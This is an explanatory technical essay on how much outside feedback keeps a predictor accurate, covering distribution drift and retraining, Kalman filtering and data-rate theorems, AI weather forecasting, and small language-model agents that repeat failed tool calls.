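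Nobody has observations of the future to test an emulator on, so researchers used the seasons as a substitute. A model trained only on winter faces warmer, wetter conditions in summer. To check whether the substitute is fair, they trained up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall, once on the cooler season and once on 1979–1988. In three of four regions, the networks that did better on the warmer season also did better on 2019–2025. In the fourth, climate change had too little effect to separate good networks from bad ones.

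They then trained 336 emulators of small-scale processes such as clouds, each on a single season. Summer may be harder to predict than winter, so they divided a winter-trained model's error in summer by the error of a model trained on summer. If the errors are 3 and 2, the ratio is 1.5, which means the unfamiliar season has increased the error by 50%. The ratio was higher when the seasons differed more, for every type of model and in every region.

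A simple physical formula for sunlight and heat at the surface, with only 38 adjustable numbers, held up best in unfamiliar seasons but was the least accurate in familiar ones. Using separate networks for clear and cloudy skies came closer to doing well in both. The rules for cloudy skies still apply in a warmer climate, even if clouds become more or less common. These tests measured single predictions, so they don't show how the extra error would build up over a long run.

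### Detecting the change

The quickest check is to compare recent inputs with the training data, which doesn't require labels (the true outcomes). This would reveal the rise in online payments on the day it happened. It would miss the criminals' tiny payments if they were few among millions of honest ones, because the mix of inputs would look the same. Input monitoring can't detect pure concept drift. It can also raise false alarms, because some models stay accurate when their inputs change.

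Other methods estimate how well a model performs after its inputs change, including those that Víquez Segura (2023) studied in *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*. One simple method uses the model's own probabilities. If the model approves 1,000 payments and gives each a 2% chance of fraud, about 20 of those approvals should be wrong. This estimate is reliable only while the 2% is correct, and concept drift changes the true chance of fraud.

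Detecting a rise in the error rate requires many true outcomes. If the real error rate is 2% and a bank checks 100 payments a month, chance typically moves the measured rate by 1.4 percentage points, enough to hide a rise to 3%. With 2,500 checks, chance typically moves it by only 0.3 points, so the same rise is easy to see.

### Loans that nobody made

A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within two years has to wait two years for complete results. If it makes 600 loans a month, it will make another 14,400 before it has complete results for the first month's loans. Early missed payments may give a warning, but they only help predict default.

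The bank never learns whether the other 400 applicants would have defaulted. Suppose it lends to anyone with a predicted default risk below 10%. The accepted applicants have an average risk of 5%, and the rejected ones, mostly temporary workers, 30%. Then the government introduces a scheme that covers loan payments between jobs, and the real risk among the rejected group falls to 8%. The bank should now lend to them, but neither input monitoring nor accuracy monitoring would detect the change, because the same kinds of people still apply and accepted borrowers still default 5% of the time, as the model predicted.

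If the risk among accepted borrowers had risen instead, the bank would eventually have noticed. But it can't discover which rejected applicants would have repaid, and retraining on its own records doesn't help, because they contain no recent loans to similar people. Unlike in model collapse, every label is real, but the model's decisions determine which applicants have one.

To find out, the bank could lend to a few rejected applicants at random. If it accepted 20 of them, it would expect about 6 defaults at the old risk and 1 or 2 at the new one. Two or fewer defaults would be good evidence of a change, because that would happen less than 4% of the time at the old risk. If nothing has changed, the bank would expect to lose money on several bad loans.

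### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

A developer can retrain a model at fixed intervals or wait until monitoring shows a problem. Retraining at fixed intervals is simple and works even when nobody notices the drift, but it wastes effort when little has changed and is slow to correct for sudden changes. Retraining every six months, for example, leaves a sudden change uncorrected for three months on average.

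An alarm based on true outcomes is faster than a retraining schedule only if the outcomes arrive quickly. If the bank learns of fraud within a week, it may be able to retrain within a month. If reports take two months to arrive and the bank needs another month of them to be sure, the alarm comes after three months and has no advantage over the schedule. An alarm based on inputs is faster but misses concept drift, so a developer might combine it with a schedule.

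Retraining soon after a sudden change may also achieve little. After one month, a training set that covers the past year still contains eleven months of the old pattern. A shorter period would be more up to date, but it would contain fewer examples and might leave out a season. Vela and colleagues describe balancing recent data against sufficient data as a serious difficulty. They add that retraining can make a model worse, for instance by erasing what it learned earlier, which is one reason hospitals have avoided automatic retraining.

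Frequent retraining is too expensive to be practical for large language models, according to *Temporal Generalization* (2025). How often a developer can retrain also affects which model to choose. In the portrait test, the convolutional networks were the better choice for a developer who could retrain often, but they lost their advantage when the model had to last for decades.

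## How much outside feedback is enough?

Retraining corrects a model's parameters, but feedback during a rollout has to correct the current state. The amount of feedback needed depends on how fast errors in that state grow. For simple systems, control theory gives exact limits.

### Combining a prediction with a measurement

Suppose a chemical vat heats itself, so that any departure from its target temperature grows by 20% a minute, and random disturbances typically add 1 degree a minute. The operator has a model of the vat and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 degrees. The Kalman filter, published by Rudolf Kalman in 1960, combines the model's predictions with the thermometer's readings. It keeps an estimate x̂ of the vat's state and a variance P, the expected squared error of that estimate.

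In the prediction step, the filter uses the model to move the estimate forward by a minute. The old error grows by the factor a, as in the error recurrence, and new disturbances add a variance Q:

P⁻ = a²·P + Q

In the measurement step, the filter receives a reading y with error variance R:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K·(y − x̂⁻)

P = (1 − K)·P⁻

The minus signs in P⁻ and x̂⁻ mark values from before the measurement. The gain, K, sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. It is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the measurement, and close to 0 when the prediction is much more certain.

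For the vat, a = 1.2, Q = 1 and R = 4. The operator starts from a single reading, so P is 4. A minute later the gain is 0.63. If the model predicts that the vat is 6 degrees above its target and the thermometer reads 9 degrees above, the new estimate is 6 + 0.63 × 3, or 7.9 degrees. In this table, the thermometer breaks after the fourth minute:

| Minute | Variance after prediction | Gain | Final variance | Typical error (degrees) |
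|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.54 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.8 | no reading | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 6.5 | no reading | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 36 | no reading | 36 | 6.0 |
| 14 | 161 | no reading | 161 | 12.7 |

With the thermometer, the typical error levels off at 1.4 degrees, lower than the thermometer's own error. If the thermometer stops working, the error grows exponentially. But however large the error has grown, its variance after one reading is K·R, which is below R, the variance of the thermometer's error. If the thermometer works again in minute 15, a single reading cuts the typical error from 15 degrees to 2.

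### When measurements arrive at random

In 2004, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied a filter whose measurements travel over an unreliable radio link, so that each one arrives with probability p. For an unstable system with one variable, where a is above 1, they proved that the expected squared error stays bounded only if

p > 1 − 1/a²

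The threshold comes from the gaps between measurements. Each measurement brings the variance back below R. During a gap of k steps, the variance grows by a factor of at least a²ᵏ, and the chance that k measurements in a row fail to arrive is (1 − p)ᵏ. Gaps of that length therefore add an amount proportional to [(1 − p)·a²]ᵏ to the average variance. If (1 − p)·a² is below 1, longer gaps add less and less, and the average stays finite. Otherwise, longer gaps add at least as much as shorter ones, and the average grows without limit.

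An unbounded average doesn't mean that the estimate is always bad. For a = 2, the threshold is 75%. If only half the measurements arrive, the filter has just received one half the time, but about 1 moment in 1,000 falls at least ten steps into a gap, when the variance has grown a million-fold. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009) proved that the variance settles into a stable pattern of fluctuation at arrival rates well below the threshold, but with no finite average. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the threshold also depends on the measure of error. The size of the error grows by a factor of a per step, while the variance grows by a², so by the same argument the average size stays finite for p above 1 − 1/a, or 50% for a = 2.

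Measurements that arrive at regular intervals without fail keep the error bounded for any a, because they limit the length of every gap. But if one arrives at every fourth step and a = 2, the variance can still grow more than 250-fold between measurements.

A bounded error can still be large. Sinopoli and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the predictions is at least Q/(1 − (1 − p)·a²). For a = 2, this lower limit is 5Q if 80% of measurements arrive and 25Q if 76% do.

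The proof assumes a linear system, normally distributed noise, and independent arrivals. The filter must also use the correct values of a, Q and R. With several variables, the largest growth factor replaces a. The formula is then exact if the measurements cover the whole state or if errors grow in only one direction. Otherwise, the true threshold can be higher.

### How many bits a controller needs

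A measurement in this theorem is a number with unlimited decimal places. The data-rate theorem instead gives the number of bits per step needed to keep an unstable system under control.

Suppose a = 1.5, disturbances are at most 1 in size, and the state is within 10 of its target. A sensor sends the controller one bit indicating whether the state is above or below the target. If it is above, the state lies between 0 and 10 and will grow to between 0 and 15. The controller subtracts 7.5, which leaves the state within 7.5 of the target, or 8.5 after the disturbance. As the procedure repeats, this bound falls to 7.4, then 6.5, and approaches 4. This is the error recurrence with a/2 in place of a, because each bit halves the range before the next step multiplies it by a.

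In general, b bits divide the range by 2ᵇ, and the range stays bounded only if this outweighs the growth:

b > log₂|a|

*Control Capacity* (2017) explains the limit by writing the state in binary. If a = 2, each step moves every digit one place to the left, and a digit that was too small to matter crosses the binary point, so the controller has to learn at least one new digit per step to keep up.

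The limit applies to the average number of bits per step. For a = 1.1, one bit every seven steps is enough, because seven steps enlarge the range by a factor of 1.95 and one bit can halve it. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) settled the case in which every message has the same size. The sensor needs one more possible message than the whole-number part of a, so one bit per step is enough when a is at least 1 and less than 2.

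The proof covers disturbances with no upper limit, which would eventually push the state outside any fixed range. From time to time, the sensor uses its bit to report whether the state is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the state again.

The two thresholds rise together:

| a | Minimum share of measurements that arrive | Minimum bits per step |
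|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17% | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | 36% | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 56% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 75% | 1 |
| 10 | 99% | 3.3 |

To keep the error bounded, feedback must remove uncertainty faster than the system creates it. If a, the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error, is below 1, the error stays bounded without any feedback. In dead reckoning, where a = 1, position fixes at any steady rate are enough.

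Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, showed that both thresholds follow from one condition. If a message of b bits arrives with probability p, and otherwise nothing does, the expected squared error stays bounded only if

a²·[(1 − p) + p/4ᵇ] < 1

This gives the data-rate theorem when every message arrives and the arrival threshold when b is unlimited. Unreliable feedback has to carry more information on average than reliable feedback. For a = 1.1 and p = 20%, one-bit messages are not enough, even though they supply an average of 0.2 bits per step and the data-rate theorem requires only 0.14. Two-bit messages are enough.

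In systems with many variables, the required bits add up over all the directions in which errors grow, according to a result by Nair and Evans cited in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003). With growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.58, or about 1.6 bits per step, because the direction in which errors shrink needs none. If the channel can also garble messages, each direction in which errors grow needs its own reliable stream of information, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*.

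### Restarting a weather forecast

Errors in large-scale weather patterns double in about 1.5 days, so the error growth factor a is about 1.12 per six-hour step. If errors grew in only one direction at this rate, limiting them would take only a sixth of a bit of feedback per step. But errors in the atmosphere grow in a vast number of directions, and errors in small features grow much faster.

Forecasting centres therefore use "tens of millions" of observations to start each new forecast (*FuXiWeather2*, 2026). Data assimilation blends them with a short forecast from the previous cycle, called the background, to produce the analysis. Forecasting and blending are the two steps of the Kalman filter, carried out on a huge scale. For a state of a million numbers, the full table of variances and correlations would have a trillion entries, so centres have to approximate it.

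*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) confirms that most AI weather models still start from such an analysis. The AI model takes over the prediction step, but a conventional system that includes a physics-based model still supplies the outside feedback.

That feedback arrives late. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) calculate in *WeatherNext 3* that the latest available global analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old. An error that doubles in 1.5 days grows by 12% in 6 hours and 26% in 12. WeatherNext 3, which Google runs operationally, uses hourly satellite images as well as analyses. At 14:00, for example, the latest analysis is from 06:00, but the latest image is from 13:00. The model can therefore issue a new forecast every hour, which Rasp and colleagues say improves short-range forecasts, particularly of rain.

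Other models forecast from observations without a conventional analysis as input. GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather were early examples, and FuXiWeather2 produces its own global analysis and a ten-day forecast within minutes. ObsCast, a regional model, uses no data from physics-based models even in training. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), which introduces ObsCast, claims state-of-the-art results for short-range regional forecasts but says that models of this kind still perform significantly worse than operational physics-based systems.

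This may be because some of them discard the background to simplify training. In the vat example, a model that did this would set the gain to 1 and rely on the thermometer alone, which would raise the typical error from 1.4 degrees to 2. Such models have also lacked estimates of their own uncertainty, and without those estimates a system can't calculate how much weight to give a new observation. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tries to supply them.

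Observations also leave gaps. When Rasp and colleagues trained part of their model on weather stations, its predictions had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations each hour, with values from analyses and short forecasts.

### Biased, late or about the wrong quantity

The theorems assume that measurement errors average out to zero. Suppose the vat's thermometer always reads 3 degrees too high. The filter's estimate then settles 3.8 degrees too high, because the model enlarges the error by a fifth each minute and the next reading removes only about half of the difference between the model's prediction and the reading. The filter still reports a typical error of 1.4 degrees, since it calculates P only from a, Q and R. Weather analyses have known biases in rain and surface temperature,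 and a model trained only on those analyses learns the same biases. Testing the model against the same analyses wouldn't reveal them.

Late feedback corrects the estimate of a past state, and the error has grown since then. If every thermometer reading arrives ten minutes late, the typical error in the vat's predicted temperature never falls below about 13 degrees. The error stays bounded, but the operator may need to act before the reading arrives. For this reason, Sinopoli and colleagues treat a long-delayed reading as lost.

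Frequent, accurate feedback doesn't help if it concerns the wrong quantity. In inertial navigation, errors in height grow exponentially, and fixes of latitude and longitude alone can't stop them. Control engineers call a system detectable if its measurements eventually reveal every error that doesn't shrink away on its own. The measurements need not cover each variable directly. For example, repeated position fixes can reveal an error in velocity, because it makes the estimated position drift from the true one.

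Finally, a predictor can receive good feedback but give it too little weight. Suppose a filter for a ship at anchor assumes that the ship never moves, so a = 1 and Q = 0. Its estimate is the average of all the fixes, and after 100 hourly fixes the gain is only 1%. If the anchor then drags and the ship drifts a mile an hour, the estimate moves only half a mile in the first ten hours. The *Delphy*'s navigator made a similar mistake when he trusted his reckoning over the radio bearings.

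### Agents that repeat a failed call

When an agent's tool call fails, the agent usually gets a quick and accurate error report. The software adds the failed call and the error message to the model's context, and the model tries again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this makes small language models less likely to repeat the failed call, using six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

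Gumaan made each failing call by altering a correct one, for example by leaving out an argument. He then compared each model's probability of writing the failing call before and after the failure appeared in its context. That probability rose for every model. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the average probability of the failing call rose from 6% to 54%.

When the models always chose the most likely token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The three SmolLM2 models account for almost all of that average, with rates of 27% to 43%. One Qwen model had a rate of 3%, and the other two models never reproduced the call.

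To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral message saying that the software had recorded the call. The neutral message alone produced 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying a string in their context, as they did with planted wrong answers in conversations. A more detailed error message made no measurable difference.

He also let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, where the mistakes were its own:

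| What the software did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the error | 33% | 16% |
| Blocked the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |

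Deleting the attempt did worst because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. This model always chose the most likely token, so the same context led to the same call. With random sampling, a fresh attempt could differ.

Blocking repeated calls didn't help the model solve more tasks, because the model often had no correct alternative. Telling it not to repeat calls did help it solve more tasks, but the effect on repetition could have been due to chance.

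These models are tiny by current standards. Within each family, the larger models showed a weaker effect. A line through all six results puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the figure.

### A closed loop without new observations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a feedback system for language models that forecast time series, such as electricity use. The system, F-LLM, works like this:

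1. The language model predicts the next block of values.
2. The software compares the values in the model's context with the model's own predictions of them.
3. A small neural network uses those differences to estimate the error in the new block.
4. The software adds this correction to the block, appends the result to the context and returns to step 1.

At the start, the context consists of real observations, so the differences are real errors. As the forecast proceeds, corrected predictions replace the observations. In the main tests, the context held 672 values and the longest forecasts were 720 values long, so the context for their last 48 values contained no observations.

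Nothing that happens after the forecast begins can change F-LLM's correction. If demand for electricity suddenly fell, F-LLM would continue exactly as before. Despite its name, it is therefore open loop with respect to the outside world.

Such a correction can still improve a forecast. On two datasets, F-LLM's squared error was 4% to 9% lower with the correction than without it. The correction seems to have removed a steady bias rather than stopped errors from compounding. Stopping compounding should have helped longer forecasts more, but the improvement on the weather data was about 5% at both 96 and 720 steps, and on the electricity data it rose only from 4% to 5%.

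Zhang and colleagues also prove that the forecast error stays bounded in a simplified version of the system. The limit is

(γ + η)/(1 − q)

where γ is the largest one-step error, η is the largest mistake in the estimated correction, and q is a growth factor that must be below 1. The proof assumes that η is bounded, which is most of what needs proving. A network that always output a correction of zero would have an η as large as the forecast error itself, and the formula would then give no limit. Without new observations, nothing guarantees that η stays small as the forecast drifts. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that the analysis motivates their design and doesn't guarantee that the full system is stable.

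### How far the theorems apply to language-model agents

A developer would need a value for *a* to apply the thresholds to an agent. In Serval's counting task, the error in a false count stayed the same size, so *a* was 1. In theory, corrections at any steady rate should then be enough. But the theorems assume the predictor uses every measurement it receives, and the model sometimes ignored a single correction.

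For most work, it isn't clear what the growth factor *a* would measure. An agent that misunderstands one function in a program may do no harm, or it may spoil every later edit. Neither outcome is a distance that grows by a steady factor. *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, extends the data-rate question to nonlinear systems, but only those that change smoothly and without randomness, and whose full state is observable.

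*Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) considers systems that grow unpredictably, which may be closer to how AI predictors behave. Suppose an error halves on most steps but quadruples on a random one in ten. In a typical long run, the error shrinks towards zero, but the average squared error across all runs grows by a factor of 1.8 per step because of a few runs where the error becomes huge. A developer who looked only at typical runs would conclude that the agent needed no checks.

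Counting bits is useful even without a value for a. A test that reports only pass or fail supplies at most one bit. If one line in a 1,000-line program is faulty, and each line is equally likely to be the one, finding it takes about ten yes-or-no answers. An error message with the line number supplies the same information at once. A developer can also measure how often an agent needs such feedback by planting errors and varying the time between checks.
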